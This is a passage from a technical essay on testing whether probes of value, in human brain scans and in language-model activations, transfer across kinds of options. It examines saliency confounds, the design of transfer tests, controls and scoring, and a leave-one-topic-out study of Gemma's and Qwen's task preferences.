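| Both | 1 to 9 | 0 |

A probe that measured saliency perfectly would look like an excellent value probe on any new family of rewards, but it would rank punishments in almost exactly the reverse order of their value.

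Zhang and colleagues scanned 18 people as they looked at shapes that signalled a possible monetary gain, monetary loss, pleasant face or electric shock to the ankle. Each outcome came in four strengths, with monetary gains ranging from $1 to $100. Average activity in the vmPFC rose with value and had no significant relationship with saliency. The ventral striatum, a reward region deep in the brain, tracked both. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex showed the U-shaped response of a saliency signal. The U shape could also arise if a voxel contains some neurons that respond to rewards and others that respond to punishments.

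This is good evidence that the vmPFC carries a value signal that is not just saliency, but the patterns that transferred in the founding studies could still have reflected saliency. Zhang and colleagues did not train a classifier on one category and test it on another. They found the general value signal mainly in average activity, which the Dublin researchers had removed before training. When they compared the finer patterns directly, they found that the vmPFC encoded the type of outcome, but they found no general value code there. A separate analysis of the main ways vmPFC activity varied did find one component related to value and type together.

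### Sight and sound

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, tested transfer between sight and hearing. Their 26 participants chose between 10 shekels for certain and a lottery, such as a 45 per cent chance of 50 shekels, which they either read on a screen or heard through headphones. Classifiers trained on brain activity from the written lotteries were then tested on activity from the spoken ones, and vice versa. In the vmPFC voxels where transfer was statistically significant, accuracy averaged 59 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance.

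That figure overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the voxels where transfer failed. Even with no signal, about 5 per cent of voxels would pass the significance test, and their average accuracy would be above 50 per cent. The same voxels passed in different people, which is better evidence. One cluster at the front of the vmPFC passed in 85 per cent of participants.

It is less clear that the classifiers decode value. High-value lotteries tend to involve larger sums or better odds, whether people see or hear them. The alternative was always 10 shekels, so people usually chose the high-value lotteries and pressed the same button to do so. Shuster and Levy found similar accuracy in the thalamus, the amygdala and even the cerebellum, which fits a general state such as alertness at least as well as a dedicated value code. All the lotteries offered gains, so saliency could also explain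 the results.

Dang, Antono and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a control task in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024). Twenty people chose between tones, between coloured patterns, or between a tone and a pattern, and learned from experience which option was currently rewarded. In the control task, they saw and heard the same things but followed instructions to keep or switch their previous choice.

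Classifiers could decode value within each sense in both the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the orbitofrontal cortex, but they transferred between sight and hearing only in the vmPFC. In the orbitofrontal cortex, separate patches about 2 centimetres apart tracked the value of sounds and of images. The transfer analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance.

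In the control task, where people followed instructions, the orbitofrontal signals disappeared, as value signals should, but the vmPFC signal remained. Dang and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC has a general role in representing the final choice, whether value or an instruction determined it. The vmPFC, where the classifiers transferred, may therefore encode which option a person is about to take rather than how good it is.

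### The same objects with different goals

A better way to rule out descriptive features is to change what people want while keeping the options the same. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked 30 people to imagine that they had crashed on a desert island with a cargo of 120 everyday objects and needed either to light a fire or to anchor a boat. A wooden chair is good for burning but useless as an anchor, and a safe is the opposite. Across all objects, usefulness for one goal had a correlation of only 0.12 with usefulness for the other, so a classifier that had only learned to detect wood would not have transferred between goals.

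The researchers trained classifiers to tell more useful from less useful objects under one goal, then tested them under the same goal and the other one:

| Region | Accuracy, same goal | Accuracy, other goal |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 54.3% | 50.0% |

In the vmPFC, the classifiers lost no accuracy when the goal changed. Classifiers trained on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were the most accurate within a goal but did not transfer to the other goal. This difference between the regions is suggestive but was not statistically significant. The experiment also did not rule out saliency as an explanation, since an object that would save one's life is likely to attract attention whatever the goal.

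The brain may still partly represent old values after a goal changes. In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals*, Moneta, Garvert and colleagues (2023) trained 35 people to associate colours and directions of movement with points, then told them on each trial which of the two counted. Activity in the vmPFC carried information about which feature counted, its value, and the value of the feature people were supposed to ignore. When the vmPFC represented the ignored value more strongly, it represented the relevant one more weakly. A probe could therefore pick up the value an option would have had in a different context.

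### Choices for oneself and for others

Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019), in *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, reported the broadest transfer. People chose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, or between safer and riskier gambles, both for themselves and for someone else. Ten people did both tasks. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, above the vmPFC, classifiers transferred between self and other and between the two tasks. Seven of the eight cross-task combinations of training and test conditions were significant, and the eighth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Classifiers trained on the vmPFC failed even when tested on the same condition they were trained on.

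But Piva and colleagues decoded the value of the chosen option minus the value of the rejected one, which measures how clear-cut a choice is. When the difference was small, people took longer to choose and the region was more active. The same region did not detectably encode the value of the chosen option on its own. The classifiers may well have learned to recognise hard decisions, which feel much the same whether they involve waiting or risk, rather than a shared scale for comparing options.

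The closest animal version of the test comes from mice that learned whether each of six odours predicted a reward. In *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, models trained on "value cells" predicted the value of an odour left out of training better than models trained on other neurons. This is partly because the researchers had picked those cells for responding to the odours along a single value scale. The study still shows that some individual neurons respond this way, which fMRI cannot show.

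### Does the brain contain economic values at all?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) question an assumption behind much of neuroeconomics, that some neurons or regions have the specific job of encoding value. The main evidence for it is that the activity of many neurons varies with subjective value, as researchers estimate it in particular tasks. An earlier version of their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), proposes that the brain does not represent value.

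One of Hayden and Niv's reasons is that economists infer utilities from choices, and choices alone don't show what mechanism in the brain produced them. A neural signal that correlates with utility may therefore encode something else that accompanies being chosen, such as attention or preparation to act. Hayden and Niv suggest that people and animals may often learn directly what to do in a situation, without first computing a value for each option. This alternative resembles the family-specific heuristics that a transfer test is meant to detect.

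Transfer between categories answers only part of this critique, because a signal for attention or for the final choice could also transfer. Experiments that alter neural activity are more informative. Shortly before Hayden and Niv's paper, Ballesta and colleagues published experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. According to Washington University in St. Louis, changing the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex changed how appealing the monkeys found each juice, and so which one they chose. This is strong evidence that value signals there affect choice. However, the monkeys chose only between juices, so the experiments don't show that the same neurons would compare juice with a different kind of option, such as social contact.

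By contrast, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* reports recordings and manipulations of neurons in rats during a task that separates learning from choice. The value signals supplied expected rewards to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which used them to update later expectations. The signals did not directly drive the rats' choices. A value signal can therefore be real and decodable even if an animal does not use it to choose.

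Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices whose values they have experienced directly. They favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task, which the brain can use to predict outcomes, including their value. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, seek a middle position and describe the region as a "value-making" network. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, still suggests that the medial orbitofrontal cortex may convert values into a common currency so that an animal can compare diverse options.

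### What the brain results teach about the test

The effects are very small. If a classifier's readings for high-value and low-value options form two bell curves with the same spread, its accuracy is Φ(s/2), where s is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread. An accuracy of 59 per cent then means that s is 0.46 and the correlation between the readings and the labels is 0.22. An accuracy of 52 per cent means a correlation of 0.05.

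Much of this weakness probably comes from the scanner, since each voxel combines the signals of many neurons. In the vmPFC of Castegnetti and colleagues' participants, accuracy was no higher within a goal than across goals. Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, so the same weak transfer in a language model would be stronger evidence that its value codes had little in common.

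Shared and specific codes also occurred together in the same brains, as they do in language models, sometimes in neighbouring regions and sometimes in a single region.

The saliency problem also arises in language models. A probe trained only on tasks that a model likes could learn how strongly the model reacts to a task, and would then transfer to every other family of liked tasks. Testing the probe on tasks the model would rather avoid can reveal this, because a probe that measures strength of reaction would rank the most disliked tasks highest.

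## How should a transfer test be designed and scored?

A transfer test always yields a number, and careless design can move that number by more than the effect researchers are looking for. A sound test has six steps:

1. Choose option families that differ in form as well as content, and include options the system would rather avoid.
2. Have the system choose between options, including many mixed pairs, and show each pair in both orders.
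3. Fit utility scores to the training options and to the test options from separate sets of choices.
4. Show the system each option alone and record its activations.
5. Train a probe on some families and apply it, without retraining, to the rest.
6. Repeat with the roles reversed, so that every family serves for both training and testing.

### Preparing the data

Families of options need to differ in form because a probe can detect how the options are written. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to tell a small language model's lies from its honest answers, using 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history). The probe scored perfectly on all six combinations of training and test subject. But all the facts were simple, such as capitals, chemical symbols and dates, so the probe may have relied on their shared format. *Rift* leaves a test across formats to future work.

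Showing pairs in only one order can badly distort a result. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used a small network to predict, from a language model's activations, which of two replies a person had preferred. The paper's first version reported 95.2 per cent accuracy, but the test had always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran that test, accuracy was 94.9 per cent in the original order and 19.2 per cent with the replies swapped. Averaging each pair's score over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7 per cent.

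Information can also leak from the training data into the test. In Kirin's study, a linear probe's score fell from 84.5 to 61.5 per cent once no pair contributed to both the training and test data. The leak is harder to see with utility scores, because fitting them to all the choices at once makes each test option's score depend on comparisons with training options. Gilg and colleagues avoided this by training their probes on one round of choices and testing them on another round with different tasks.

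Two separate fits each have their own zero and unit, so researchers cannot compare scores across them. To test mixed pairs, they can include new options from the training families in the second round and check the probe's readings directly against the choices.

Recording each option alone keeps the coming choice out of the activations. A linear probe trained on the difference between two options is still the same kind of reader as one trained on single options, as Kirin points out, because

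w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

A linear probe that appears to compare two options is equivalent to one that scores each option separately and subtracts the scores. It therefore cannot show whether a network stores a value for each option or only the result of comparing them.

In the fifth step, researchers should choose the layer and the penalty on large weights using the training families only. If they pick the layer that works best on the held-out family, they have used that family for training. Work on truth probes shows that the choice of layer can have a large effect.

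### What each control excludes

A text-encoder baseline tests whether the content of the options is enough to explain the transfer. Researchers train a second probe on the same utility scores, but from the output of a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers and makes no choices. If this probe transfers just as well, the transfer is not evidence that the network represents the options' value in addition to their content. The network may still do so, because the baseline can also carry information about value. Gilg and colleagues note that their baseline may have picked up some evaluative structure, since it was also trained to predict utility scores and such structure may help in modelling language generally.

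Probing a copy of the network with random weights shows how much accuracy a probe can get from the architecture and the input alone. Such probes can be accurate because a random network still passes on information about which words the text contains.

The test can also be run on the base model, which is the language model before the further training that makes it an assistant. If a probe on the base model's activations predicts the assistant's utility scores in new families equally well, the assistant training probably did not create the direction the probe reads. But a base model can already represent a great deal. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred better to cases of agreeing with the user in the base version of Llama-70B (0.74, where 0.5 is chance) than in the chat version (0.62).

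Training a probe on shuffled values shows how much of its score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every English word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising words.

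| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could have memorised nearly everything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the random task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label.

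Transfer tests already limit memorising because the test options are new, but shuffling can still show whether a probe has learned about individual options or only about their families. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind, with positions in a chain of reasoning in place of option families. One gives everything at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the items at each position. A transfer test could similarly shuffle utility scores within each family. This keeps the family averages but scrambles which option has which score, so a probe that does equally well on shuffled scores has learned only which families the system prefers.

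Researchers can rule out a shared cue by matching the options on it, for example by testing only harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. A more revealing test uses options where the cue and the value conflict. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) did this with two directions in language models, one for whether an answer is correct and one for whether the model judges it correct. On answers from new datasets where correctness and the model's judgement conflicted, the judgement direction scored above chance in all 16 comparisons (0.54 to 0.82). The correctness direction scored below chance in all 16 (0.21 to 0.49), so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Both methods work only for cues that researchers have thought of.

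Researchers can also remove the probe's direction from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. When Gilg and colleagues did this repeatedly, the new probes predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the first one had, but performance on left-out topics collapsed after the first removal. The transfer therefore relied mainly on one direction.

Researchers can use the same method to test whether transfer depends on a suspected cue, such as harmfulness. If a value probe still transfers after they remove a direction for harmfulness, the transfer did not need that direction. It could still depend on harmfulness, because a network may encode harmfulness along several directions.

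### Why correlation within a family is not enough

A shared value scale must have the same zero and unit across all families of options, and a correlation within one family cannot show whether it does.

Suppose that three options in family A are worth 1, 2 and 3, and three in family B are worth 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The probe reads family A correctly but reads every option in family B three points too low:

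| Option | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Probe reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation within family B is 1. But the lowest reading in family A is above the highest in family B, so the probe ranks the A option higher in all nine mixed pairs. That is correct for only three of them (A2 over B1, A3 over B1 and A3 over B2), which is worse than chance. An error in the unit also reduces accuracy. If the probe read family B at half its true value, with no other error, it would get five of the nine pairs right.

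Mixed-pair accuracy needs its own baseline, because the options in one family may be more valuable on average. In the example, always choosing the B option would be right in six of the nine pairs. Researchers should therefore report how often always choosing the same family succeeds, and focus on families whose values overlap.

A network may have a common currency even if the probe's accuracy on mixed pairs is poor. The network's activations also encode the kind of option, and if the probe's weights partly overlap with that information, every reading in a family shifts by the same amount. To check for this, researchers can estimate one constant correction for the family from a few mixed pairs, apply it, and test the probe on the others. If the constant is enough to correct the readings, the probe had the right ranking and unit for the family, and only its zero point was wrong.

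Studies of whether a language model's answers are correct face a similar problem. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports separately how well its probes rank answers and how closely the probes' probabilities match the actual share of correct answers.

### Pooled scores and ceilings

With many families, researchers often leave out each one in turn and pool the predictions before computing a single correlation, as Gilg and colleagues did with their 14 topics. This blends two abilities, ranking options within a family and predicting how families differ on average:

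pooled covariance = average covariance within families + covariance of the family averages

Success on either part can hide failure on the other. In the example above, the correlation is 1 within each family but only 0.28 when all six options are pooled. Conversely, if differences between family averages make up 60 per cent of the variance in utility scores, a probe that predicts each family's average but doesn't distinguish options within a family has a pooled correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77.

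Pooled scores can also mislead because their chance level isn't always zero. A probe that has learned nothing predicts the average value of its training options for every held-out option. Leaving out a highly valued family lowers that average, so the probe makes its lowest predictions for the most valued families. If the families are the same size and the 60 per cent figure holds, its pooled correlation is −0.77.

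Researchers should report the average correlation within held-out families, the pooled correlation and mixed-pair accuracy. They should also compare each result with that of a probe trained on the target family, since a family with noisy utility scores will produce low scores however well the probe transfers.

Dividing the transferred probe's accuracy by that of a probe trained on the target family makes weak probes look better than they are. If the transferred probe reaches 60 per cent and the target-trained probe 75 per cent, the ratio is 80 per cent, but random guessing would score 67 per cent by the same measure. Measured from chance, which is 50 per cent here, the transferred probe recovers only 10 of the 25 available points, or 40 per cent.

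Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends placing every probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs alone predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input:

share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then probed them for the total weight of the evidence. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² (the share of the variance it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This happened because the new data contained less information about the total weight, not because the probe failed to generalise. The ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered rose from 78 to 82 per cent.

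In real language models, nobody knows the true ceiling on a probe's score, and the score of a probe trained on the target family is an imperfect estimate of it. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

### Why transfer can work in only one direction

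A probe trained on family A may work on family B while a probe trained on B fails on A. One cause is a cue that correlates with value in only one family. Difficulty might correlate with value in mathematics, as in the earlier example, but not in fiction. A probe trained on mathematics might then read value and difficulty in equal parts. On fiction, the difficulty part is noise, and the probe's output has a correlation of 0.71 with value if value and difficulty vary equally. Difficulty doesn't help predict value in fiction, so a probe trained there reads value alone and works perfectly on mathematics.

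*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a pattern of this kind when it moved truth probes between different wordings of a prompt. The probes transferred worst to the wording without a telltale cue. In one Llama model, average scores on that wording ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 depending on the layer, compared with 0.72 to 0.999 among the wordings with the cue.

Differences in noise and in the spread of values also cause asymmetry, because the correlation in the angle formula depends on both. A one-sided result is therefore a reason to look for a cue, but not proof of one.

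Gilg and colleagues measured the asymmetry of probe transfer between seven personas. Across the 21 pairs, the median gap between the two directions was 0.19 in correlation, and the largest was 0.45, between an evil persona and a mathematician. A probe's accuracy on its own persona poorly predicted how well it transferred. The probe for a slacker persona was the most accurate on its own persona and the worst on others, and the reverse was true of the probe for a contrarian. A slacker's choices may depend mostly on how much effort a task takes, which would be easy for a probe to read but would help little in predicting other personas' choices.

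Averaging the result of transfer from one kind of option to another with the result of the reverse transfer would hide the gap between them. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which studies a direction for whether a model agrees with an opinion, plots each transfer result next to its reverse so that readers can see the gap.

Training on more families reduces the influence of any cue that belongs to just one of them. Suppose that each of k training families has its own misleading cue, as strong as difficulty was in the mathematics example, and that the final probe averages what it would have learned from each family. Each cue then has a weight of 1/k. If all these cues vary independently of value in a new family, the correlation with value there is

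r = 1/√(1 + 1/k)

The formula gives 0.71 for one training family, 0.89 for four and 0.96 for 13. A cue that all the training families share keeps its full weight. The formula also assumes that every family encodes value along the same direction. If that is false, training on diverse families may not help.

### The precedent of truth probes

Researchers have tested transfer much more widely for truth than for value. In many studies, they have checked whether a probe that separates true from false statements on one subject also works on others, with mixed results.

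One favourable study, *how well do truth probes generalise*, used Llama-2-13b-chat and 18 datasets, ranging from news topics to comparisons of numbers. It trained about 1,500 probes with eight methods at ten layers and tested each on every dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36 per cent of probes achieved more than 80 per cent of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the target dataset. The best achieved 92.8 per cent on average. These figures are ratios of raw accuracies, so they look better than they would if accuracy were measured from chance. The datasets also clustered by which of three earlier papers they came from, which suggests that transfer depended partly on how the questions were written.

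Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report the unfavourable result in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven tasks, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, but did much worse on most other combinations. Neither training on the other six tasks together nor using a more complex probe solved the problem.

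The zero point did not transfer either. With their usual cut-off, probes trained on six tasks accepted an average of 34 per cent of the wrong answers on the seventh. In the worst fifth of cases, they accepted at least 69 per cent.

Most of the datasets in the favourable study give the model a statement or answer to read, while Azizian and colleagues studied answers the model had produced. A network could have one direction that represents whether a text is true and several that represent whether its own answer is likely to be right. The number of training tasks may also matter, since Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

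Transfer may also fail because the search for the direction was poor. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricted probes to a few of the directions along which a Llama model's training activations varied most. When these directions were chosen well, the probes detected deception in three new datasets nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets.

The result of a transfer test can also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the probes classified almost all the original kind of statement correctly but almost all the negated kind incorrectly. In the middle layers, probes trained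 the same way worked on both. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would have concluded that the model has no general direction for truth.

Poulis and colleagues also found that a statement's truth became readable in later layers when checking it took several steps, as in arithmetic or counting how many of five cities are in Germany. This makes it more plausible that a network finishes computing the value of short and long requests in different layers. Researchers should therefore find the layers where a probe trained on each family works well before they interpret a failure to transfer.

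## Does a probe trained on some kinds of task predict a language model's choices among others?

Gilg and colleagues ran the most direct transfer test for value in language models. They trained value probes on all but one topic of a large set of tasks, then tested them on the topic left out. The probes predicted utility scores almost as well on left-out topics as on topics used in training. How strongly this supports a shared scale depends on what the probes detect and how different the topics are.

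### The experiment

The tasks came from five public collections. Each task is a single prompt of the kind someone might type into a chatbot.

| Collection | Contents | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real requests to ChatGPT | 25% |
| Alpaca | Short instructions and questions | 25% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 25% |
| STRESS-TEST | Requests that press a model towards ethically questionable help | 15% |
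| BailBench | Harmful requests that models tend to refuse | 10% |

Gilg and colleagues used 5,000 tasks for training and 1,000 for testing. A language model sorted the tasks into 14 topics, including mathematics, coding, fiction, persuasive writing and harmful requests. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba, then chose between pairs of tasks, and the researchers fitted utility scores to each model's choices.

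The probe is a ridge regression, which finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (μᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here μᵢ is the utility score of task i, hᵢ is the list of activations for that task, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is the usual penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. The exact value of α mattered little. For Gemma, the correlation on validation tasks stayed between 0.86 and 0.87 as α rose from 1,000 to about 21,500.

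For the transfer test, the researchers left out each of the 14 topics in turn and pooled the predictions.

| Model | Familiar topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The drop in correlation is small for Gemma but larger for Qwen. The squared correlation is the share of variance a probe can explain, so the unexplained share rises from 25 to 30 per cent for Gemma and from 11 to 24 per cent for Qwen. Qwen's probe apparently relied more on features that are useful only within particular topics.

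The earlier post on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported nearly the same figures for Gemma, 0.86 and 0.82, using 10,000 tasks in 12 topics. The result therefore does not depend on one way of dividing up the tasks. The post also reported that the probe predicted Gemma's choice between two tasks correctly 77 per cent of the time. The utility scores themselves predicted it about 87 per cent of the time, so the probe achieved 27 of their roughly 37 percentage points above chance.

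In a replication on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the probe reached a correlation of 0.915 on new tasks but did poorly on safety topics, which it predicted better when they were left out of its training. The post's explanation is that the model refused about a third of the harmful requests, which made their utility scores unreliable and added noise to the training data.

### Is the content of the tasks enough?

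Gilg and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as their text-encoder baseline. For both language models, probes on the model's own activations did better than this baseline, in correlation and in the share of pairs they ordered correctly. The gap widened on held-out topics, so the kind of content this encoder captures does not fully explain the transfer.

However, the encoder has 8 billion parameters and Gemma has 27 billion, so Gemma may simply describe tasks in more detail. A fairer comparison is the base version of Gemma, which has the same size and architecture but no training as an assistant. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used the base model's activations to predict the assistant's utility scores:

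| Source of the probe's input | Correlation on held-out topics | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, assistant | 0.82 | 67% |
| Gemma, base model | 0.63 | 40% |
| Small sentence encoder | 0.35 | 12% |

The base model's 0.63 is surprisingly high for a model trained only to continue text. The post offers two explanations. A model may learn from text by many people to represent what the current writer or character values, and assistant training may then reuse that ability. Alternatively, the base model may have purely descriptive features that happen to correlate with the assistant's preferences.

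A follow-up in the comments supports the descriptive explanation. A reader objected that the 22-million-parameter encoder was too weak to be a fair baseline. Gilg then tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B and found that it got "almost all the way" to the base model's performance, with a similar pattern across topics. A detailed description of the tasks therefore seems to be enough for a correlation close to 0.63, so we need not assume that the base model evaluates them.

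The remaining gap, between 0.63 and 0.82, is the better evidence for valuation, but it may also have a more mundane explanation. Gilg read the assistant's activations at a marker between the user's message and the reply, and the base model's at the last token of the prompt, because the base model had not been trained with such markers. Assistant training may cause a model to combine information about the whole request at that marker, which would help a probe whether or not the information is evaluative.

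The pattern across topics counts somewhat against this explanation. The assistant's lead over the base model was largest for safety-related requests, mathematics and coding, which developers concentrate on in later training. A general improvement in gathering information would probably have spread the gain more evenly.

The same reader suggested a better test, which would use two models with different preferences. If a probe reads a model's own valuation, each model's activations should predict its own choices better than the other model's activations do. If one model simply represents tasks in more detail, its activations should predict both models' choices better. Gilg worries that language models tend to prefer similar tasks, so the two models would have to be chosen carefully.

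### One transferable direction among several

When Gilg and colleagues repeatedly erased the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, here at layer 32, new probes still worked on familiar topics, but their performance on held-out topics collapsed. If w is a direction of length 1, erasing it means replacing each list of activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, if h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w·h = 2, and h′ is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Now w·h′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The result is also 0 for every other task, so the next probe has to find a different direction.

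Gilg and colleagues attribute the collapse to topic-specific features encoded by the later directions. Gemma probably has many such features, since it has 5,376 activations per token at each layer.

The collapse also counts against the idea that transfer depends on many weak signals spread across the activations.

The experiment may overstate how strongly transfer depends on that direction. The first probe was trained on all the topics, including each one the researchers later held out, so erasing its direction could remove information specific to the held-out topic along with anything general. Choosing the direction without data from the held-out topic would be a stricter test.

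### Ranking within topics and between them

The headline correlations pool all topics, and Gemma's average preferences differ greatly between topics. It strongly favours mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests. Among the tasks with more reliable scores, the three ranked lowest were all harmful requests, including one about bribing employees to leak information. A probe could therefore get a high pooled correlation mostly by predicting which topics Gemma favours.

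The pooled figure sets a limit on how far this can go. Let B be the share of the variance in utility scores that lies between topic averages, and let ρ be the probe's correlation within topics. Even if the probe predicts every topic average perfectly, the pooled correlation r cannot exceed

√(B + (1 − B)ρ²)

Rearranging this gives the lowest within-topic correlation that is consistent with the pooled results:

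| Share of variance between topics | Minimum ρ, Gemma (r = 0.834) | Minimum ρ, Qwen (r = 0.872) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.45 |

If half of the variance lies between topics, both probes must rank tasks within unfamiliar topics fairly well. But if 70 per cent does, Gemma's probe could achieve its pooled result without being able to rank tasks within topics at all.

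The experiment with erased directions helps settle this. Gilg and colleagues computed a separate correlation within each of 13 held-out topics and averaged the results, so differences between topics could not contribute. Performance could not have collapsed unless the first probe had been ranking tasks within topics it had never seen.

Predicting the average for a topic left out of training is also a form of transfer. A probe trained without fiction has no direct information about how Gemma values fiction compared with coding, so if it places fiction correctly, it must be using something the topics share.

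Most random pairs of tasks from 14 topics combine two different topics, so the share of pairs that the probes order correctly is relevant to comparisons across topics. But in the leave-one-topic-out test, the two readings for such a pair come from different probes, each trained without one of the two topics, so the result does not show that a single probe would put two unfamiliar topics on the same scale. Researchers could test that by leaving out two topics at once and comparing the probe's readings with the model's choices between tasks from those two topics.

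### Changing the mix of tasks

Gilg and colleagues checked whether the result depends on which collections they used. They removed one collection at a time, along with every comparison involving its tasks, and each time fitted new utility scores and trained a new probe for Gemma.

| Collection removed | Correlation of new and old utility scores | Cosine of new and old probe directions |
|---|---|---|
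| WildChat | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| Alpaca | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| MATH | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| BailBench | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| STRESS-TEST | 0.974 | 0.801 |

The utility scores of the remaining tasks hardly changed, so a task's score does not depend much on which other tasks were in the pool. The probe directions changed more. A cosine of 0.705 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, but the directions are still far more similar than chance would predict, since two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional activation space would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

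Removing any tasks would cause some of this change, because a probe trained on fewer tasks has noisier weights. Removing the same number of tasks at random would show how much. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether the probe depends on Alpaca's tasks in particular or only on the amount of training data.

These refits compare each new probe with the old one instead of testing it on the collection it never saw, so they measure the stability of the direction, not transfer. Testing it on that collection would be useful because competition problems, short instructions and real user requests differ in style as well as subject, and truth probes have sometimes done worse when the source of the questions changed.

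### Could the probe be detecting harmfulness?

A probe that detected only harmfulness could still reach a high pooled correlation. Suppose that a tenth of the tasks are harmful and that their mean utility score is three within-group standard deviations below that of the harmless tasks. A probe that gave every harmful task 0 and every harmless task 1 would have a correlation of 0.67 with the utility scores across all tasks.

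Three of the results from Gilg and colleagues make it unlikely that this is the main explanation:

- Removing BailBench, the collection of harmful requests, changed the probe's direction less than removing any other collection. This is partly because BailBench is the smallest, but a probe that mainly detected harm should have depended on it heavily.
- The text encoder separated harmful requests from harmless rewrites of them better than the probe did when both read the user's message. If transfer relied on harmfulness alone, the encoder should have transferred at least as well, but it did worse.
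- The first probe ranked tasks within held-out topics, and most of the topics, such as mathematics and coding, contain few harmful requests.

None of these is decisive. WildChat and STRESS-TEST also contain some harmful requests, which might be enough to teach a probe the same direction. The simplest check would be to train and test the probe only on harmless tasks and see how much transfer remains.

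Other cues are harder to rule out because the researchers did not match tasks for length, difficulty or openness. Gemma's three favourite tasks, again among those with more reliable scores, were a storytelling introduction, a coding prompt that asks for a creative analogy, and a comic story based on a television series. All three invite invention, though they belong to different topics. A probe that detected how much a task invites invention could therefore rank tasks in several topics without detecting how much the model values them.

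This cue could not explain everything, because Gemma also favours mathematics problems with fixed answers. But a ridge regression can combine several such cues, and a weighted sum of five or six might transfer well between topics. The strongest evidence against this possibility comes from changing a model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same, for example by giving it a different persona.

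### How different are the topics?

The topics are much more alike than food and money are in the brain experiments. Every option is a text task that a user has requested, and the model only has to write a reply. The probe was never tested on other kinds of option, such as receiving money, ending a conversation or causing an event in the world.

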